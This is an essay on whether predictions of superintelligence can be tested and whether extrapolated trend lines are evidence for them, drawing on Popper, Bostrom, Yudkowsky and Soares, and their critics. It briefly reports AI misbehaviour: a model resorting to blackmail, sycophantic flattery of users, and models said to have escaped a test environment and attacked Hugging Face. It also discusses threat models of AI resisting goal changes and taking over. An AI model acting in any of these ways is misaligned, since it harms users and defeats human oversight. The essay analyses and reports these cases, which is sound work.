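# Unfalsifiable claims about superintelligence and extrapolated trend lines as evidence

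## What the predictions say and how a chart comes to support them

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. People have predicted it since the 1960s, and many now expect it within years. Critics complain that no observation could ever show these predictions to be wrong. They also object to the evidence, which is often a chart of past measurements of machines with a trend line extended into the future. The best-known current chart comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The futurist Ray Kurzweil drew similar charts well before that.

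### Superintelligence and general intelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

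Writers now mostly say "superintelligence". In his 2014 book of that name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the word to an intellect that performs far better than humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Wilks (2019) quoted a second wording from the book in a lecture, noting that Bostrom concedes its vagueness. This version requires the machine to beat "the best current human minds", a harder comparison, but only across "many very general cognitive domains", a looser scope. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) had required superiority in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

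These differences matter when someone has to judge a particular case. A machine might prove theorems and write software better than anyone alive but be hopeless at calming a frightened patient. It would arguably satisfy "many very general domains" but would fail "practically every field", so two people could watch it work and disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence, and means a machine that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. In a passage from his 2014 book quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Bostrom grants that calculators beat people at arithmetic and chess programs beat them at chess, but says the deeper issues begin with machines general enough to "substitute for humans across the board". There is no agreed test for AGI. According to the website for Eliezer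 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whether ChatGPT is already generally intelligent depends on what the term means. As the same page points out, nobody could name the day on which computers began to play chess at a human level, but that day had certainly passed by the time one could crush the world champion. Superintelligence might be easier to recognise than AGI for the same reason.

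People also disagree about how far superintelligence is from human-level AI. Good thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the two are far apart. His 2026 essay, *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, treats the "singularity" that technology executives have announced as a step beyond AGI and complains that none of them has defined it. He doubts that it will happen at a single identifiable moment, since intelligence has many dimensions and machines have advanced unevenly along them.

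### Falsifiability and the missing date

The word "unfalsifiable" comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper (1959) proposed distinguishing the claims of empirical science from other claims by whether experience could refute them. He gives an example in the opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, because a dry day would refute it. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is true whatever the weather, so no observation could refute it, and it can't help anyone plan for the day.

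A falsifiable claim is one that evidence could contradict, and it may still be true. Popper did not think unfalsifiable claims were meaningless, and he held that some of them, such as early speculation about atoms, had helped science progress.

He also noticed that general claims and claims of existence behave in opposite ways. Take "all swans are white". A million white swans do not prove it, and a single black one refutes it. Now take "a black swan exists somewhere". One black swan proves it, and no number of white swans can refute it, because the black one may be on the next lake, or may not have hatched yet. Popper, whose own birds here were white ravens, traced this to the absence of any limit in space and time. Nobody can search the whole world to establish that a thing "does not exist, has never existed, and will never exist". Observation can decide such a claim in one direction only.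 (Refutation is tidier in logic than in practice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* points out, he accepted that one conflicting observation is never enough for working scientists, since the observer may have made a mistake.)

Building a superintelligence would confirm the claim that one will arrive, but no amount of time without one would refute it, because someone could still build one later. The opposite claim, that nobody will ever build one, is like "all swans are white" because a single counterexample would refute it, but no amount of waiting could prove it. By Popper's criterion, only the second claim is falsifiable, but that is not evidence for either claim.

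A date makes such a claim testable. If someone predicts that "superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2030", people can check on 1 January 2031 whether it has. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build his machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which refutes "it will exist by the end of 2000" but does not affect "it will arrive". It also counts against Good's own prediction without strictly refuting it, because he said only that the machine would probably be built by then.

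Predictions with earlier deadlines are also riskier. Popper held that the more a statement rules out, the more content it has. A prediction of superintelligence by 2030 rules out every future in which it arrives later, while one for 2100 rules out far fewer futures. The later prediction is falsifiable in principle, but hardly anyone who makes it today will be alive when the deadline passes.

Popper also allowed that an existence claim, though untestable on its own, can become testable as part of a theory. Chemists had reason to think that an element with atomic number 72 existed, but they failed to find it until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. After that, they knew what to look for. A forecaster with a chart hopes to work out when to look in a similar way, by getting a date from a regular pattern instead of guessing.

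### Three kinds of growth

The regularity is usually a rate of growth. Growth is exponential when the quantity's doubling time stays constant and superexponential when it shrinks. Sigmoid growth follows an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

All three quantities in the table below start at 1 and double, or very nearly double, in the first year. The exponential one keeps doubling every year. The superexponential one takes a tenth less time for each doubling than for the one before. The sigmoid has a ceiling of 100. The figures in brackets are discussed below.

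| Year | Exponential | Superexponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (0 cm) | 1 (0 cm) | 1 (0 cm) |
| 1 | 2 (1.0 cm) | 2 (1.0 cm) | 2.0 (1.0 cm) |
| 2 | 4 (2.0 cm) | 4.3 (2.1 cm) | 3.9 (2.0 cm) |
| 3 | 8 (3.0 cm) | 10.4 (3.4 cm) | 7.5 (2.9 cm) |
| 4 | 16 (4.0 cm) | 28.8 (4.8 cm) | 13.9 (3.8 cm) |
| 6 | 64 (6.0 cm) | 415 (8.7 cm) | 39.3 (5.3 cm) |
| 8 | 256 (8.0 cm) | about 39,700 (15.3 cm) | 72.1 (6.2 cm) |

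The exponential column is hard to read on an ordinary vertical axis. If the value for year 8 is 25.6 centimetres high, the value for year 3 is 8 millimetres high, and the early years are hard to tell apart. A logarithmic axis solves this by giving equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 128 to 256. The bracketed figures are heights on such an axis, with one centimetre for each doubling. An exponential quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, so on this axis it rises the same distance every year and forms a straight line.

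A quantity that starts at *a* and doubles every *d* years has the value *a* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* years. Its logarithm to base 2 is log₂ *a* + *t*/*d*, which is a straight line with slope 1/*d*, so a shorter doubling time gives a steeper line. On the same logarithmic scale, superexponential growth bends upwards and a sigmoid flattens.

Half a centimetre of height on this logarithmic chart always represents a factor of about 1.4, so a point near the top that looks close to the line may miss it by a large amount. After two years the three curves are within two millimetres of one another, but by year 8 they have reached 256, nearly 40,000 and 72.

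In the superexponential column, the first doubling takes 1 year, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on. These times add up to exactly 10 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years and the formula has no finite value at year 10. No physical quantity can grow that way, so anyone who extrapolates with such a curve needs to explain where it stops applying.

### From plotted points to a date

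To make a prediction from a chart, a forecaster measures machines at several dates, plots the results, fits a curve to them, and extends it past the last point. The forecaster then marks a level on the vertical axis and labels it with a human ability. The predicted date is when the curve crosses that level.

Bostrom's 1998 paper follows these steps with computing speed on the vertical axis. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Bostrom extrapolated from there using Moore's law, with processor speed doubling every eighteen months, or every twelve on the latest data of the time. He compared the projected speeds with two estimates of the human brain's capacity. His own, based on counting neurons, synapses and signals, was roughly 10^17 operations a second, while the roboticist Hans Moravec's, based on the retina, was 10^14. The lower figure is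 some 67 times the speed of the 1997 machine, or about six doublings, and Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach it between 2004 and 2008. For the higher figure he gave 2015 or 2024, depending on the doubling time. Overall, he argued for expecting superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century.

Each of the four steps needs a different kind of support, as Bostrom's notes show. The points must all measure the same thing. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder for whom Moore's law is named, had counted how densely engineers could pack circuits onto a chip. Others later applied the law to speed, which was valid only while density and speed rose together. The curve must also be the right one, with the right doubling time, which had changed from one year to two and back to about one. Over the roughly seventeen doublings to Bostrom's higher estimate, choosing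 eighteen months instead of twelve delays the date by about nine years.

Extending a trend line requires a reason to think that whatever produced the past growth will keep producing it. Bostrom wrote that physical limits must end Moore's law sooner or later, and he gave it little predictive power beyond about 2012. He thought speed might well keep doubling after that, but "we cannot use Moore's law to argue that it will". By that standard, the law could not support his own dates of 2015 and 2024. He did expect better methods of simulating neurons to bring those dates forward, but that is a separate argument that is not in the chart.

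The label on the threshold raises two difficulties. The first is where to put the line, though exponential growth makes errors there matter less. Bostrom's two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand or more, but a thousandfold increase is only ten doublings, which take ten to fifteen years at his rates. He remarked that a tenfold error would shift the date by three to five years. The second difficulty is whether crossing the line means what the label says. Faster growth doesn't resolve this, because a computer as fast as a brain is not necessarily as clever as one. Bostrom knew this and argued separately, from neuroscience and from what researchers knew about learning in neural networks, that the software would come too. His prediction depends on that argument at least as much as on the chart, and a reader who sees only the line and the label could miss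 it.

Strength in one step does not make up for weakness in another. Flawless measurements, for example, do not justify the label. A person who is 80 per cent sure of each of the four steps, and treats them as independent, should be about 41 per cent sure that the whole argument holds.

We should ask separately whether anyone can test the prediction that superintelligence will arrive within years and whether an extrapolated trend line is evidence for it. A forecast with a firm deadline may rest on a worthless chart, and a very good chart may accompany a prediction too vague to be proven wrong.

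## The case that these predictions cannot be tested

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could refute. The three founded Mechanize, an AI start-up, and write that their critics think its work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares, well-known opponents of AI development who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect AI systems trained by anything like today's methods to end up with preferences very unlike human ones. They argue that once such systems become more powerful than people, the systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

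### The argument against Yudkowsky and Soares

Barnett and colleagues ask that the prediction of a hostile superintelligence follow from a theory with evidence behind it. They concede that it would be unreasonable to ask to see one. Nobody can observe a superintelligence yet, so the evidence has to come from systems that exist. A theory about how training shapes a machine's preferences ought to have consequences for today's systems too. If it makes testable predictions only about superintelligent machines, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

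Barnett and colleagues then try to show that the theory in the book is of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares list six examples of present AI behaviour, including a model from the AI company Anthropic that resorted to blackmail, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. They think a theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that every example is a familiar human vice, so a theory of human drives would predict it at least as strongly. They add that millions of people use these systems every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

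Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting each new result to their theory after the fact. Both men were writing about AI long before chatbots, but according to Barnett and colleagues, neither foresaw language models, or that machines so good at language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly. Yet both have always maintained that their theories fit new developments. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether the two reinterpret their old claims or whether those claims were vague enough to fit anything. They quote no earlier text by either man, so this part of the case rests on their own summary of many years of writing.

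Barnett and colleagues say that the theory cannot be tested, but also that it would "most naturally predict" plotting by present-day systems, which people do not find. That would make the theory testable, and wrong. Their charge makes most sense if the theory has two versions. The plain version implies visible malice now, and the evidence counts against it. The version that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, in which the malice is hidden or comes later, avoids the test. Barnett and colleagues are objecting to the retreat from the first version to the second.

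A claim can be falsifiable in principle but "functionally" unfalsifiable because no one can check it in practice. Like "all swans are white", the claim "any superintelligence built by present methods will kill everyone" would be refuted by one counterexample, a superintelligence that left people alive. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect that running this test would kill the testers, so the observation that would refute their claim is too dangerous to make. For other claims, it may be too far off or too expensive.

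All of this is about what a superintelligence would do. Whether its drives are alien or human has no bearing on when it arrives, but two parts of the argument also apply to arrival dates. One is the demand for predictions about the period before the event. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a prediction that doesn't meet this demand. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people could be surer of a coming "singularity" than of the process that would produce it, which "cannot yet be predicted" and was in any case "not important". Yudkowsky has likewise answered his critics that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. Forecasters who extrapolate a trend line do better, since the line implies where next year's measurement should fall, though a correct prediction would support only the trend and not the claim that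 a particular threshold on it marks superintelligence.

The charge of explaining things after the fact also applies to any forecaster who has a reason ready when the predicted date passes. More generally, a prediction that superintelligence will arrive can be untestable in five ways.

### No date

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave an example in *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024. He wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days", and added, "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there."

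Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, worked out that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 days is just under fourteen. Counted from the day Altman's essay was published, that range runs from March 2030 to June 2038.

If June 2038 passed without superintelligence, Altman would not have been wrong. He said only that it was possible, and possible things often fail to happen. He also allowed for a delay of any length. The part he was confident about, that "we'll get there", has no deadline, so like "a black swan exists somewhere", it can't be disproved by the lack of an example so far. The number makes the sentence sound like a forecast, but with these qualifications it doesn't rule out any arrival date.

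This is a fault in principle, and a forecaster could fix it by naming a year and a level of confidence. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, Altman has since named a year, predicting in 2025 that AI would exceed human intelligence across the board by 2030. People will be able to check that soon if they agree on what "across the board" means.

### No agreed definition

In July 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity" (Fortune, 2026), and Sam Altman told the podcast *Relentless*, "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported that Altman's remark came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

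It is hard to say what would have proved either man wrong, because "singularity" has several meanings. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* traces one of them to Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge meant a point beyond which nobody can predict the future. Kurzweil meant a merging of human and machine intelligence, which he expects around 2045. Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories. Two months earlier, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had said that humanity was only "in the foothills of the singularity". In 2025, Altman himself had described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, and had distinguished it from a system rewriting its own code without people.

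Marcus replied by considering several definitions of the singularity. If it means technology beyond human control, he wrote, people can still switch these systems off, and a person at OpenAI had launched the test that ended in the attack. If it means merging with machines through brain implants, that has plainly not happened. If it means something far beyond any human, as Good defined it, he found the claim laughable. He listed ten things that a machine as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his count current AI could do at most two.

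Marcus is persuasive on each definition, but he had to supply them all himself, and Altman can always say he meant something else. Without a shared definition, two other people who commented on Altman's remark judged it by different standards, one by who does the research and the other by who is in charge. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed it, because Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The author James Barrat agreed with Altman and cited the Hugging Face attack as proof that AI had "slipped from our control".

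Shivam suggests that recursive self-improvement, at least, is a threshold people can check in principle, since a system either does it or doesn't. The "larval version" makes that doubtful, because a company can hand over its research to machines gradually. Traders on the betting site Polymarket avoid this problem by betting on a company's announcement. IBTimes UK reported that they put an 11 per cent chance on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2026. Anyone can check whether OpenAI has made the announcement, but it would be weak evidence of what the system can do.

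### Assumptions that absorb a miss

Even when a prediction has a date and a definition, its failure may not refute the theory behind it. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis by itself. To derive an observable result from a theory, a physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that nothing else is interfering. A wrong result shows that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to knowledge in general in 1951, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis. A believer can therefore often save a theory by dropping an auxiliary assumption.

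When a prediction fails, it can be reasonable to keep the theory and revise another assumption instead. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated using Newton's law of gravitation. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the law and gave up the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They worked out where such a planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity.

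In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a standard for judging cases like these. He held that the members of a research programme protect a hard core of ideas by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it, and he didn't blame them for that. He called a programme progressive when the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true, as happened with Neptune. He called it degenerating when its members only adjust their assumptions to fit facts that somebody else has already found.

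In these terms, Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of running a degenerating programme. The theory of alien preferences makes a prediction about today's chatbots only if we assume that a chatbot's behaviour reveals its preferences. Chatbots mostly behave well, and Yudkowsky and Soares drop the assumption. "LLMs are noisy sources of evidence," they write, because companies trained these large language models to imitate people and wanted a friendly product to sell. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could doubt anybody's good behaviour in the same way. Someone who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

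I think Yudkowsky and Soares are partly right here.

Chatbots' makers trained them to be friendly, so we should expect friendliness whether the theory is true or false, and misbehaviour despite the training is stronger evidence. But if misbehaviour makes the theory more probable, good behaviour has to make it at least slightly less probable. The theory's proponents call a chatbot's assurances "not very much evidence", which is compatible with this.

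Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are similarly hard to refute. In Kurzweil's view, as Fisher and Severini describe it, each technology follows a sigmoid and levels off, but a new one then takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. When a trend flattens, a believer can conclude that the next technology is on its way. Kurzweil builds this succession into his theory from the start, which is better than adding it after a failed forecast. But the claim can be refuted only if he also says how long a lull can last before it counts as evidence against him.

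### A probability for something that happens once

Many forecasters give a probability instead of a flat prediction. The most heated dispute is about "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, but much of it also applies to forecasts of the arrival of superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. An astronomer can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike by using a physical model to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones. A forecaster with neither can only offer a personal judgement and point to a good record on other questions.

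Critics argue that extinction by AI has no reference class and no reliable model, so every published figure is a judgement, and these judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on other forecasts, put it at 0.38 per cent. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which the estimates of a worried group and a sceptical group differed by a factor of 250.

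A good record also cannot settle who is right about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both state the true probability, except that one never goes below 1 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the better forecaster score higher, we would need to compare about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. This problem does not apply to most forecasts of superintelligence, since somebody who puts the chance at 40 per cent by 2035 is not forecasting a rare event.

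Forecasts of superintelligence, like forecasts of AGI, have no track record. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), no forecast of AGI has been resolved, so none can be scored. People who do well on short, precise questions, such as whether a system will reach a given test score by next year, may do badly on long, vague ones. AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but there is no data on how much weight to give each group's predictions.

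In *Not Even Wrong*, the Cosmos Institute asks anyone whose p(doom) is 30 per cent, "What outcome would show this was wrong?" A good outcome would not, because the estimate gives it a 70 per cent chance. The institute's example of a good probability comes from John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the mistake would have been clear from the records.

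Some people reply that a p(doom) only expresses a degree of belief and so needs no reference class. The Cosmos Institute, drawing on the philosopher Alan Hájek, answers that we cannot put a number on extinction by AI until we decide whether to treat it as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a whole species, or a change without precedent. Each description suggests a different number, and we have no principle for choosing among them.

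The question about the 30 per cent proves less than it seems to, because a dry day doesn't refute a 30 per cent chance of rain either. We trust weather forecasters because it rains on about 30 per cent of the days to which they give that chance, and the institute's complaint is that p(doom) belongs to no such set. But a single outcome can favour one forecaster over another if the question has a deadline. Suppose Ann gives a 90 per cent chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030, Ben gives 10 per cent, and it hasn't arrived by then. Ben gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance and Ann gave it 10 per cent. The ratio of nine to one is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly the outcome favours Ben's view over Ann's. People usually quote p(doom) without a deadline, and if the worst happened nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. A forecast that superintelligence will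 arrive by a given date avoids both problems.

Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, raises a different objection, that a single number mixes up chance and ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of a star at 1/3, based on those three sides. But you know of only one star among all six sides, so the evidence for a star supports just 1/6. The chance could also be as high as 4/6, because all three hidden sides might have stars.

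Two people can both say "25 per cent" with very different amounts of evidence, and a listener can't tell the difference from the number alone. One may have strong evidence, a quarter of it for the event and three quarters against. The other may put a weight of 0.001 on the event happening, 0.003 on it not happening, and 0.996 on not knowing.

### A test that comes only with the event

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals, and a time after, when it would succeed if it tried. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap," they write, and the solutions then have to work after it on the first try. They mean this as a warning about safety methods, but the gap also makes the warning hard to refute, since people can observe only weaker machines beforehand. One reader commenting on a repost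 of the essay by Barnett and colleagues accepted this, arguing that the relevant behaviours probably won't appear until systems are very capable.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp gap. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice and correct problems. As evidence they cite OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became much more controllable as the company fixed one fault after another. But if there is a gap, all of those models came before it, so their record can't rule it out.

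A prediction that superintelligence will arrive suddenly can be hard to test in the same way. Suppose Good's intelligence explosion begins only when a machine can design a better one. Someone who expects this could see years of slow progress as the period before the explosion, and a sceptic would expect slow progress too, so those years would do little to show which of them is right. A prediction of gradual arrival is easier to test because it implies that machines will reach certain abilities along the way.

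Even if the singularity happened, people might not recognise it straight away. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Bostrom, who compares the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the edge can never return, yet from inside "everything still seems the same as before".

### "It will never happen"

The claim that superintelligence will never arrive is falsifiable, but people who make it can escape refutation in much the same ways as people who predict it. The claim has no deadline. Unless the sceptic has said beforehand what would count as intelligence, he can decide that whatever arrives isn't really intelligent. And there is no better reference class for a probability of zero than for one of 95 per cent. The Cosmos Institute makes this last objection to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose p(doom) it gives as 0 per cent, arguing that nobody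 can rule out something that has never happened and whose conditions nobody has tested.

Andreessen also accuses his opponents of making unfalsifiable claims. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument into premises. He holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. He also assumes, without saying so, that destruction by AI is an extraordinary claim. That assumption is a judgement about the event's probability before anyone looks at the evidence, and it needs support just as his opponents' judgements do. If nobody can test a claim, that is a reason to doubt any confident estimate of its probability, including zero.

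Fisher and Severini think those who call the transformation inevitable bear the heaviest burden of argument. But they trace both camps' views to the same three nontechnical questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what path technology follows over the long run.

A sceptic can still make a prediction that could be proved wrong. Marcus says that superintelligence will most likely not arrive this decade, and he took his list of ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. If machines can do all ten by the end of the decade, he will clearly have been too pessimistic.

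## The case that falsifiability is the wrong demand

Marcus's ten tasks make a good test because he and his opponents expect different results. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, believes all testing works this way. He thinks a theory is never falsifiable on its own, only relative to another theory. Two theories are falsifiable relative to each other when people can expect to see something that will shift their confidence from one to the other.

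### The symmetry argument

Kokotajlo illustrates this with a cartoon of a dog in a burning room. Someone who warns that the dog will die also predicts that the fire will grow and the room will get hotter. Someone who thinks the fire will go out predicts the opposite, so the two can check who is right. But a third person might agree that the fire will grow and think the dog will somehow survive. Until the end, that person expects to see the same things as the pessimist.

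Kokotajlo concludes that if nothing can distinguish the warning from the reassurance, the reassurance is as untestable as the warning. He adds that people who warned about AI spent years arguing with others who thought general AI would not come in their lifetimes. He says many of those opponents now accept that it is coming, dispute only what it will do, and call that remaining disagreement unfalsifiable.

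Critics in the same online discussion answered that the relation is not symmetric. Looking out of the window can refute "the sky is green", but not "the sky might be green or not", which is consistent with any observation, like Popper's forecast that it will rain or not rain. They preferred theories that observations could refute.

Kokotajlo's definition leads to much the same conclusion by different reasoning. He would compare "the sky might be green or not" with a rival such as "the sky is blue". A blue sky counts in favour of the rival, because the rival gave it a higher probability. So both sides can agree that a theory that allows every outcome does worse than one that correctly rules some out.

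The symmetry doesn't justify confidence in either theory, though, because observations that both imply can't favour one over the other. One critic of Yudkowsky's research institute argued that anyone who understands intelligence well enough to be nearly certain of disaster should be able to make other, unusual predictions about intelligence first. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth, for example, can predict where it will appear in the sky before then.

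Kokotajlo replies that people can also examine a theory's assumptions and compare how simple the rival theories are. That is true, but then the confidence comes from the arguments, and others can ask how good those arguments are.

### Events that arrive without warning

Some events may give no advance sign that could be used as a test. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. The brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one. If the people doing the work could be so wrong, outsiders should expect to do worse, since the date depends on what the best-informed people know.

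"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" takes its title from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who were alone responded, but only a tenth did when two actors sat with them and ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because everyone in the building knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects nothing similar before AGI, because any earlier sign will be "arguable". When the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier than they had thought.

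Two famous misjudgements don't show how often experts are surprised. Yudkowsky grants that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. To know how much weight a prediction of "fifty years" deserves, someone would have to collect the correct predictions as well as the wrong ones.

Yudkowsky has also asked sceptics for the kind of testable prediction that critics demand. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that accuracy on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, was then between 50 and 60 per cent and would not reach 80 to 90 per cent. Within months a result reached about 70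 per cent, which did not refute the prediction. Yudkowsky argued that people who claim to know what will be impossible in ten years should have easier two-year predictions ready. The same reasoning applies to people who are sure how AI will end.

A reader's comment on the essay models an event with no warning as rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always twenty more rolls, however long you have been rolling, even just before the 1 comes up. A forecaster who understood the die perfectly would give the same estimate before every roll and still be unable to predict when the 1 would come.

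But the rolls carry information about which die it is. With a twenty-sided die, the chance of seeing no 1 in the first twenty rolls is about 36 per cent. With a thousand-sided die it is 98 per cent. After sixty rolls without a 1, the figures are about 5 per cent and 94 per cent, so the run is about twenty times more likely with the thousand-sided die. A person who expects superintelligence to come without warning can therefore still make a testable claim, as long as they give the chance of its arriving each year, because without that figure no length of wait counts against them.

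Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap after which a safety method has to work the first time, and this is a separate reason to think that no test will come in time. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, an earlier list of reasons for pessimism, compares the problem to the early decades of neural networks, when researchers mostly used a complicated function inside the networks. They had time to fail, and much later they found that a very simple function worked better. He argues that on the "first critical try" with a superintelligence, people will have to manage without the simple solutions that a textbook from the future would contain.

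Barnett and colleagues object that capability will grow by degrees, but a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* holds that this misses the point. The comment describes a gap between conditions where people can learn from their failures and conditions where "failure kills the observer". However smoothly AI improves, people will have to generalise from the first to the second. Similarly, a climber who weighs 80 kilograms can test a rope with 10 kilograms, then 20, and so on up to 70, but the rope will still be untested at her weight when she first climbs on it. The earlier tests help her a great deal if the rope behaves at 80 kilograms much as it did at 70. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the equivalent assumption for AI.

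### Predicting the endpoint but not the path

In their book, they are confident about the outcome but not about how it will happen. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think there is "one easy call" to make about superhuman AI, which is that by default people lose control of it. They give the example of an ice cube, which everybody knows will melt even though nobody can calculate the path of each molecule.

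This works for ice, and a physicist can calculate the result. If a 20-gram cube at 0°C is put into 200 grams of water at 60°C, melting it takes about 6,700 joules. The water gives up about 840 joules for each degree it cools, so melting the cube cools the water by about eight degrees. Once the meltwater has mixed in, the glass is at about 47°C, ignoring heat lost to the room. The physicist doesn't need to track the molecules because energy is conserved however they move.

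The endpoint still depends on the starting conditions. If the same water starts at 5°C, it can melt only about 12 grams of the cube before it reaches 0°C. A person who knew only that ice melts in water would get this wrong. The physicist gets it right because others have measured the heat of melting and checked the law on many earlier cubes.

Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, thinks the comparison is a great place to start but objects that it makes the forecast seem as certain as a natural law. Yudkowsky and Soares have no earlier superintelligences to check their forecast against, and no conserved quantity that makes the path irrelevant.

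Thomas Malthus's population forecast shows what can go wrong when someone predicts an endpoint without an account of the events leading to it. In 1798 he argued that population, if unchecked, would double every twenty-five years, while food production would grow only by a fixed amount in each such period. Over two centuries, unchecked population would grow 256-fold and food ninefold, so hunger and misery would have to hold population down. But farmers raised their yields far faster than he had allowed, and people had fewer children as they grew richer, which changed both of the rates he had relied on. The world's population has grown about eightfold since then, and food production has grown faster still.

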